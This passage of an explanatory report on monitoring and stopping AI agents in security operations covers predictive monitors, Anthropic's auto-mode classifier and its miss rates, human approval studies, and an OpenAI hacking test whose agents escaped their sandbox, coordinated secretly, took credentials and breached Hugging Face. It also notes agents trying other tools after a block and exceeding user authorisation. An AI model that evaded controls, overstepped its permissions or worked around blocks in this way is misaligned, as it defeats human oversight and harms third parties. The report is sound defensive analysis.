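A rule that triggers only when an action is about to break it may come too late, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, is designed to predict violations in advance. It reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, then counts how often each state leads to each other state in 30 recorded runs of a task. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps (17%) that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen.

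The monitor can then work out the probability of staying safe from any state. It is the average of the probabilities for the states that can come next, weighted by how likely each one is, with 0 for an unsafe state:

P(s) = Σ T(s, s′) × P(s′)

where T(s, s′) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′. Suppose that from the present state the agent has a 70% chance of reaching a state that is certain to stay safe, a 20% chance of reaching one that stays safe 80% of the time, and a 10% chance of an immediate violation. P is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.86. If the team has set the threshold at 0.9, the monitor intervenes.

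The type of intervention strongly affects both safety and task completion. In the household tasks, the unmonitored agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4%. Halting the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6% but also cut completed runs to 10.4%, so for every 100 tasks it prevented 38 unsafe runs and lost 49 completed ones. When the monitor instead added a warning to its prompt and let the agent correct itself, unsafe runs fell only to 14.1%, but the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

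The researchers also tested the method on a self-driving system that uses no language model. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios and was under a second in three of them. A stricter threshold gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but raised an alarm on every safe run. One second is enough time for software to brake, but too little for a person to decide whether to brake.

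The method suits agents that do the same task many times. It assumes that the future depends only on the present state, and someone has to choose which facts describe that state. An agent that investigates a different incident every hour produces few repeated runs to count, so a SOC would find prediction easier for routine jobs such as installing updates.

### Uber's credential check

Uber added its inline check because alerts about leaked credentials often came too late and, according to Li and colleagues, were too numerous to review by hand. The team wrote a hook that scans each prompt before it goes to Cursor or Claude Code and blocks it if it seems to contain a secret.

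The hook uses no language model. Besides matching known patterns, it measures how random a piece of text looks. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of each character in the text and the sum runs over the different characters. Eight identical letters have an entropy of 0 bits per character, and eight different ones have 3. Machine-made keys tend to score high.

Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the check flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 (97.2%) were real. By comparison, Uber's analysts judged 34% of the detector's alerts to be real problems. The check's higher precision is why it can act without asking anyone. A mistaken block briefly annoys an employee, while a leaked key has to be replaced. Li and colleagues do not report how many credentials the check missed, which would require someone to search the prompts it let through.

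### Anthropic's classifier

Unlike secrets, most harmful actions by a coding agent have no recognisable form, because the same command can do what the user wanted or cause serious damage. Anthropic addresses this with auto mode, in which a classifier approves or refuses actions in place of the user. The company began making it the default in Claude Code in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in it from version 2.1.283.

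Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse through version control. A classifier checks everything else, including commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because hostile instructions usually appear in them. When the developers restored both, performance fell. When they instead removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

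It works in two stages. The first gives a bare yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
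|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces mistaken blocks but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. If 8.5% of calls were mistakenly blocked and errors were independent, 92% of sessions with 28.5 calls would have at least one mistaken block. At 0.4%, about 11% would. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain, since about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

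In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

After a refusal, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and returns to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

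The limit of three rarely affects a harmless session, because three independent mistakes in a row, at 0.4% each, would happen about six times in 100 million. It gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Attempts within a session are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a miss rate per action understates the risk from a persistent agent. Ray also warns that once a check changes what the agent does next, error rates from recorded runs may not hold in live ones.

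Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later improvements to the classifier. It now has more information, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public, and it may never approve sending secrets outside, whatever the user appears to have said. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a prompt injection test by another company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded. That result is weak evidence of auto mode's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off.

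Anthropic also compared the classifier with human reviewers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic cites a refusal rate of about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto as evidence that auto mode is effective. This is weak evidence, because mistaken blocks alone would produce roughly that rate in sessions of 28.5 calls.

### The stress test

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The tasks were cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The requests varied in how precise the wording was, how many objects could be targeted and how risky the setting was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.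 Claude Code's auto mode blocked 27 of those 142 and missed 115, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from coverage, since 93 of the 253 actions were of kinds that never reach the classifier. But coverage explains less of the gap than this suggests, because among the actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 64 of 91, or 70%.

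The choice of cases explains most of the remaining difference between the two rates. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so someone had already thought them wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones, where a wrong action looks almost the same as a right one. They conclude that the two rates describe different work and do not contradict each other, which seems right. A company can't predict how its own agents will behave from either rate, because that depends on how often its staff give vague instructions for work close to something important.

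Their breakdown also supports Anthropic's account of the misses. The classifier missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 78% when it concerned the widest group. The share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35% in high-risk settings. The classifier seems to respond more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether the user agreed to it. The test dates from April 2026, before the improvements Anthropic reported in August, so current rates may be lower.

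### Stopping an agent that is already acting

Since checks miss some actions, a SOC also needs ways to stop an agent in the middle of its work. Five steps are available, and each leaves something behind:

| Step | What it stops | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the harness | New tool calls | Programs that the agent has already started, and a half-finished task |
| Revoke credentials | New access to databases, email and other services | Requests that a service has already accepted, and logins that stay valid until they expire |
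| Isolate the machine | Traffic to and from it | Damage on the machine itself, and jobs running elsewhere |
| End the process | The agent and its harness | Scheduled jobs, half-written files, and a gap in the evidence if nobody saved the session |
| Undo the changes | Lasting effects of reversible actions | Anything that has left the company, and the loss of good changes made since |

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database in batches of 500, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. If the SOC stops it between the two steps, 500 records exist in both databases, and staff may begin updating the wrong copy. A paused agent still has its conversation, so it can finish the batch once someone clears it to continue. If the SOC has ended the process, a person has to work out from the records how far the agent got. Database transactions make a group of changes take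 effect together or not at all, so an agent that uses them can stop at any point without leaving a batch half done. A transaction does not normally span two separate databases, so this task would also need a log of finished batches, kept where the agent cannot alter it.

The order of the steps depends on the harm. If data is leaving a laptop, isolating the laptop comes first. If an agent on a remote server is deleting records through its own account, isolation does little, and revoking the account works faster.

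When the SOC is unsure, it should pause the agent, because a mistaken pause costs little. Under the act-or-wait rule, if a pause costs $20 in lost work and waiting would cost $2,000 in damage, software should pause the agent whenever the chance of real harm is above about 1%. In the example of the agent deleting customer records, the agent made nearly all its calls while the analyst was deciding. If the software had paused the agent when raising the alert, the analyst could still have taken the same ten minutes to decide, and the agent would have made only about 15 calls.

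Undoing an action is the least dependable step. A backup can restore deleted files but cannot retrieve a sent email. Physical actions are even harder to undo because, as Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a robot cannot un-drop an object. They tested a control layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, as did systems that only checked actions in advance. Those systems detected none of the problems that arose during an action, whereas the control layer detected 61.3%. The control layer also reduced the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and it recovered in 90.7% of cases.

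### Stopping without the agent's help

Typing "stop" is the simplest way to stop an agent, but also the least reliable. The model receives the message as more text, and reads it only after the current tool call returns. It may misread the message or give more weight to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. It may also treat the interruption as an obstacle to the task, as when the agent in the Sophos case tried another tool after a download was blocked. In the household tests in *ProbGuard*, warning the agent left more than five times as many unsafe runs as halting it.

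A stop therefore has to act on something the agent needs but does not control: the harness that carries out its calls, the account it uses, the network or the power. The agent must also lack permission to change any of these. Anthropic's default rules require the classifier to refuse actions that disable logging or alter the agent's own permissions. A stronger safeguard is to keep those settings out of the agent's reach, as companies do with its logs.

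When the harm is slow, the SOC can first ask the agent to stop. Giving it a minute to finish its batch and save its notes leaves less to repair. The SOC should set the deadline in the harness, so that the harness stops the agent whether or not it replies.

### Stopping a whole fleet

A faulty model update or a tampered add-on can make every agent in a company misbehave at once. If an analyst needs ten seconds to stop each agent, stopping 1,000 takes nearly three hours. The company needs a way to stop many agents at once through a system they all share. The identity system is a good candidate if each agent has its own identity and the company keeps a register of them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. The SOC can then stop only the agents that use the tampered add-on. If several agents share an employee's account, revoking it also locks out the employee.

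How fast the switch works depends on how long credentials last. If each agent's credential expires after 15 minutes and the identity system stops renewing them, an agent has 7.5 minutes left on average. At one call every two seconds, that is enough for 225 calls, so 1,000 agents would make about 225,000 more calls. With credentials that last one minute, they would make about 15,000, but the identity system would have to issue 1,000 credentials a minute instead of 67. A company could also have every service check each request with the identity system. This would stop the agents almost at once, but the company would again have to decide what to do when the identity system is down.

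With an inline check, the SOC can take a milder step and change the default answer from "allow" to "hold" for every action that alters something. Agents can then keep reading and analysing while people work out what has gone wrong. Anthropic lets administrators turn off auto mode for a whole organisation through central settings, which has a similar effect. Before relying on such a setting, a company should find out whether it applies to sessions that are already running.

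The switch must also block new sessions, because automated agents start on schedules or in response to events, and some start other agents. Otherwise new agents would keep starting while the SOC stops the existing ones. The SOC's own agents need a separate switch. If one switch stopped everything, an attacker could provoke the company into shutting down its own defensive agents, and analysts would have to investigate the incident by hand when their workload was highest.

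## What human reviewers catch

When an inline check holds an action for human approval, its value depends on whether the reviewer can spot a harmful request among many harmless ones. Anthropic measured how well reviewers do this before making its auto mode classifier the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command

For a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a purpose-built test environment and answered the agent's permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor's setup replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

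The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue can explain only part of this. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer requests would not have been enough to make them good reviewers. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

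Having people review the commands a classifier allows adds little when they tend to overlook the same ones. The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 it allowed, which lowered the share missed to 10.4%. If they had done as well on these commands as on the others, they would have blocked 13.6% of them, or about 16, and lowered the share to 9.5%.

Anthropic sells the classifier that won this comparison, and it chose the test conditions. The testers had no stake in the code and, unlike engineers on a familiar project, could not know which files mattered. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that people relied too much on AI mainly in experiments with paid participants who had no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when specialists did tasks that resembled their own work.

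The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. Auto mode did far worse when Ji and colleagues tested it on requests with unclear limits. The user who wrote such a request might have recognised some of the overreach, but Anthropic's study did not test that. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an engineer would catch at work, although these differences do not easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

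Anthropic's figures from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Better evidence of fatigue is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that people read them. It doesn't show much about whether they notice danger, because they may reject a plan for being a clumsy way to do the job.

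Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they cannot show which mode is riskier per session.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

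Approval fatigue in people who approve an agent's actions is the same decline that security operations centers have long called alert fatigue. Analysts who face a steady stream of mostly false alerts become less accurate or leave some alerts unexamined. Ndichu and colleagues describe alert fatigue with three measures: the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that never get a decision, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Tired analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming for the ones marked severe, and trusting the software's severity score. Each of these habits saves time but leaves gaps that an attacker can use.

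Automation bias can affect even a rested analyst with a single alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People then overlook problems the system has not flagged, or act on its wrong advice. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Disagreeing with an agent also takes extra effort in a SOC, because the analyst has to gather evidence and explain why instead of closing the ticket at once, as is usually possible after agreeing.

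Training seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice on an easy case were about 60% lower than the public's. Medical experts still followed some wrong advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 cases, about 7%, they switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one. In 29 cases the advice corrected a mistake.

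### Analysts who see an agent's verdict

The most direct evidence on security analysts comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own phishing triage agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, a control group worked without the agent, and another group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono replaced its verdicts on some of them with wrong ones and plausible explanations.

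| What the agent said | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | Caught the threat | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Condemned a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correctly | Cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrongly | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |

The verdict "malicious" made little difference, and the gaps in the first two rows could be due to chance. Analysts with the agent spent about 50% longer on malicious emails, so Bono concludes that they did not accept those verdicts without checking. The verdict "harmless" had a strong effect. It helped analysts clear harmless emails, but it also nearly tripled the share of threats they missed.

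The analysts were professionals doing familiar work, and their pay scheme gave four times as many points for catching a threat as for clearing a harmless email, so lack of skill or interest cannot explain the result. Some of their reliance on the agent was reasonable, however, because they had been told that its "harmless" verdicts were 95% correct, which was true in the test.

Bono concludes that people should not review the emails an agent classifies as harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Skipping this review saves a lot of time but catches none of the threats the agent wrongly cleared, whereas analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of them and those who worked without it caught 83%. The trial suggests that a SOC could learn what its agent wrongly closes by giving analysts a sample of the closed cases without the verdict.

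The trial also provides rough numbers for the act-or-wait rule. Its analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts and 54% of its wrong ones, compared with the 90% and 10% assumed in the payments server example. With the trial's figures, the expected cost of asking before shutting down the server rises from $120,000 to $136,000, and the harm that asking prevents falls from $90,000 to $46,000. Analysts are more likely to misjudge an email than a server shutdown, because they can phone the server's owner. Still, anyone who requires approval because they expect a person to refuse the agent's mistakes should find out how often that happens.

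### Inside working SOCs

A trial lasting about an hour cannot show how reliance develops over months. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, from analysts to heads of security, about language models in their work. In almost all the interviews, over-reliance came out as the most serious risk discussed. Interviewees mainly feared missed attacks, so a majority wanted the models to err towards false alarms.

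A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They blamed habit, time pressure, exhaustion, explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when software shares the decision. One SOC manager described people who skip a review because the tool has worked so far, "and then they skip it again and again". People tend to overstate how carefully they check their own work, so skipped reviews may be more common than the interviewees reported.

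One analyst also predicted that skills would decline, as the ability to read a paper map has, until a SOC could no longer work without its models. Several practitioners said there is already a related problem, because only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while junior staff are supposed to gain the most from using one.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) compares an assistant's drafts with what analysts filed. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC) for 14 months and built an agent, the Companion, that looked up evidence and drafted a report on each alert. It had read-only access to the SOC's systems. In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it, and the researchers studied 108 tickets from six of them.

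The analysts reused all or part of the draft text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept the Companion's verdict on 72 (67%) and deleted its recommended action on 34. They sent the Companion a further message on only 17. Their changes often reflected local knowledge. For example, the Companion was unsure about 15 alerts for a kind of network tunnel that analysts recognised as something students often set up on their own devices.

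Analysts contradicted the Companion outright on seven tickets, each time changing "malicious" to "harmless". Banstola and colleagues judge one of these a clear mistake by the Companion and the others arguable. No analyst changed any of the Companion's 38 "harmless" verdicts to "malicious". Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody reworked the tickets independently, and mistakes in this kind of verdict went unnoticed in the Microsoft trial.

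The researchers see signs of healthy caution. Once, the Companion named a web address that no source had returned, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it came from. That is encouraging, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often analysts catch fabrications.

For the first four weeks hardly anyone used the Companion. Analysts did not trust its text summaries of what it had looked up, and one insisted on repeating every search. Then the researchers added screenshots of the pages, which a text-only model could not have made up. Use began to rise, and the Companion handled almost half of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study period. Near the end one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Nobody tested whether that analyst could still work as well without it. A screenshot also shows only that a search returned a certain result, so the analyst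 still has to judge whether it was the right search.

Analysts at a multinational company also moved from scepticism to regular use. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in the company's SOC, where two researchers built tools with the analysts. An early version of one tool, which wrote database searches, filled in generic or invented values, and the analysts disliked it. They used it more after the researchers let it read the logs of the alert in question and learn from the analysts' own examples. In both SOCs, analysts distrusted a tool when they could see its faults. Neither study measured what the analysts missed once the faults had become rare.

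### What reviewing costs

The time reviewers spend checking alerts depends largely on the number of false alarms. Uber's benchmark result could not rule out 115 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. At ten minutes each, checking them would take just over 19 hours a day, which is the work of about three analysts on eight-hour shifts, not counting time spent on real problems.

Ten minutes per alarm is a fair assumption, because the three analysts who used the Companion most estimated that an ordinary ticket took them 8 to 20 minutes by hand. The same alarms would need five analysts at 20 minutes each. With 200,000 sessions a day, the SOC would need 48 analysts even at ten minutes per alarm.

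If a SOC assigns one analyst to the 115 alarms, the analyst has about four minutes for each. They will probably check less, and will rarely find out what they missed as a result. If there were ten real problems in addition to the 115 false alarms, an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 92% of the time.

An assistant can reduce the load. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its main users 30% to 50% of their time on a ticket, which would cut the 19 hours to between 10 and 13, or the work of two analysts. The estimate relies on the analysts' memory of how long manual work took. It also cannot separate the time saved by not copying data between systems, which does not reduce safety, from any time saved by thinking less about the answer.

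### Is approval a formality?

Many people in the field, including the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, hold that a person must approve any action with serious consequences. Ndichu and colleagues conclude from their survey that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Anthropic found that its classifier outperforms people, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

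Steve Tidwell, who directs threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, disagrees. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026), he calls it a "dangerous fallacy" to treat a human reviewer as the final safeguard for fast agents. He argues that nobody can audit reasoning at machine speed, so the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp that adds delay and a false sense of security. He wants people to audit the limits on an agent instead of its individual actions, though a supervisor would still have to confirm the agent's authority when it did something unusual.

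The study of 1,053 testers supports Tidwell's view in cases where people approve a long stream of commands. His alternative has also been tested, though not in a company. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved actions one by one. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data.

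People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who had written rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of it. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), so they still had to decide when the agent tried to act, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

The rules worked reasonably well when participants committed to "never" or "allow". "Never" blocked 31 unwanted actions and "allow" let through 15, so decisions made in advance stopped 67% of the overreach they covered. The numbers are small, though, and the people who chose "never" may simply have been more cautious. Yan also recruited some extra participants for the group with rules alone, which weakens the comparison. A company's security team, whose job includes writing rules, might be more willing to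 commit than members of the public, but nobody has tested this.

People blocked 59.6% in one study and 13.6% in the other. Yan's simulation had only 18 requests, described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers reviewed many commands written as code, only one of which was dangerous. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but what a request displays clearly matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers the same kinds of request in four different displays. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 24.2% when the relevant evidence was assembled for them.

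Requiring a person to approve every command is a weak safeguard. Requiring approval for only a few consequential actions can stop a good share of mistakes if the reviewer sees what is at stake. Limits set in advance can keep those requests few, but someone has to be willing to decide which actions to always allow or never allow. In all these studies, harmful actions were either far more common than at work or had no real consequences, so a SOC should test the catch rates itself before relying on them.

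### Fewer requests, with more in them

The simplest way to improve approval is to ask for it less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers given the assembled evidence took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, 28.5 requests would take nearly 16 minutes, and two would take about one minute.

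Many products offer to stop asking for approval once a user has approved something, but a tired user's approvals are poor evidence of what that user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. It is safer to drop requests for actions that are easy to undo, as in the permissions table for the invented SOC. The paper also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. This would help with agents that respond to a refusal by trying another tool.

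A plan is better to approve than a series of commands because it arrives before any harm, describes the purpose as well as the steps, and requires only one decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative form for the user, while plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. The agent may depart from the plan, perhaps for a good reason, when it finds something unexpected, so approval has to come with an inline check that holds any consequential action the plan does not cover.

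For the requests that remain, the display in the study by Hossain and colleagues is a useful model. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine unless the person reviewing it knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The display shows a quote of the user's restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a note that the file came from raw invoice rows. It does not label the request a violation, so the person still has to decide.

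Participants who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% for those with the assembled display. The difference could be due to chance, and most of the improvement over the plain prompt came from simply having the facts. People with the assembled display were slightly faster than those with the log, but they took twice as long as those with the plain prompt and found the work harder. They also approved fewer of the harmless requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Any such display also needs records that the agent did not write.

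People also need time to use what they see. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice about as often under time pressure as without it, but their errors were larger under pressure. In a SOC, the pressure comes from the damage an agent may be doing while the analyst reads. Pausing the agent first removes most of that pressure. The SOC can then ask the analyst to write down a verdict before seeing the agent's. This slows each decision, so it suits the few cases where a mistake would be serious.

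## Responding when an agent has already done harm

Pausing an agent before judging it helps only if someone on duty has the authority to pause it and knows when to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff noticed three times that agents under test were overstepping their limits, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. Agents from those tests then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers.

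OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent flawed software and asks it to break in and retrieve a hidden code. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions and relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, and some went looking for help with the test at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content they reached consisted of five datasets, whose names suggest a link to the test.

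### Eight weeks of signals

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an unofficial message channel, and forbidden internet access | A team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the channel |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
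| 4–5 July | An outage of a shared server, a second alert, and signs that somebody had taken control of the server | Took the server offline, saved its storage, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
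| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut the agents' network access |

The intrusion began 14 days after the first alert and was contained 23 days after that alert. Counting from the observation in late May, it began after 46 days and was contained after 55. Better detection would have helped after 7 July, when no alert came for 12 days, but after the June alert only a different decision was needed.

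In May, the team knew that agents were doing something their tests did not allow. OpenAI does not say whether the team could have stopped the run or whom it told. The company is now writing a list of events that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had already happened by the end of May, so with such a list staff would have reported them to the security team more than six weeks before the intrusion.

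On 27 June the responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found agents using a shared server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The explanation may have reassured them, since a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. Uber's analysts similarly found that some alerts came from their own security staff testing the company's defences. But knowing the source of an alert doesn't make the activity acceptable. The agents had permission to attack only the target in their task, not the network around it.

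It is also unclear who could have ended the run. OpenAI's report describes the on-call staff as advising, and the company has since promised clearer rules about who may stop a run, which suggests the staff were not sure. A rule written in advance could have settled both questions by requiring whoever was on call to pause any test, whatever its purpose, whose agents act outside their assigned systems. Under the act-or-wait rule, if repeating an interrupted run costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above about 1%.

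Responders to the outage opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. They removed a shared login, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's vendor. These steps would have been sensible for an ordinary software flaw, but the agents that had exploited it were OpenAI's own, and on 7 July the company started more of them on the same test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

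The decision to restart therefore mattered at least as much as the decision not to stop. Somebody outside the team that wants the results should approve a restart, after reading every earlier report about the same test. In July, that person would have seen the internet access from May, the messages from June and the captured server together. Each has a fairly innocent explanation on its own. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have".

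On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents on OpenAI's own network read 956 stored secrets and took control of a group of servers. Some of them ran on a different model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind, so the danger had not ended with the intrusion on 13 July.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, though OpenAI does not name weekend staffing as a cause. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents also moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since set up serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

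### The checks these agents lacked

OpenAI's products include protections that the tested agents lacked. One is auto-review, in which a second model judges tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, much like Anthropic's auto mode. OpenAI ran auto-review on recorded sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. When OpenAI repeated the test with the harness and standing instructions from its products, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

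OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it used them on most of its internal coding agents but not in these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A monitor that only reads does not change what a model can do, so wanting to measure the models' full ability was no reason to leave it off.

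The estimate may overstate the monitor's performance, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident with this kind of behaviour in mind. Anthropic's comparable monitors would have missed the worst of its own incidents. A page is also only an alert, and OpenAI's staff had already received an alert two weeks before the intrusion. An extra day of warning would have prevented the break-in only if the person on call had responded differently from the person on call in June.

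### Stopping by default

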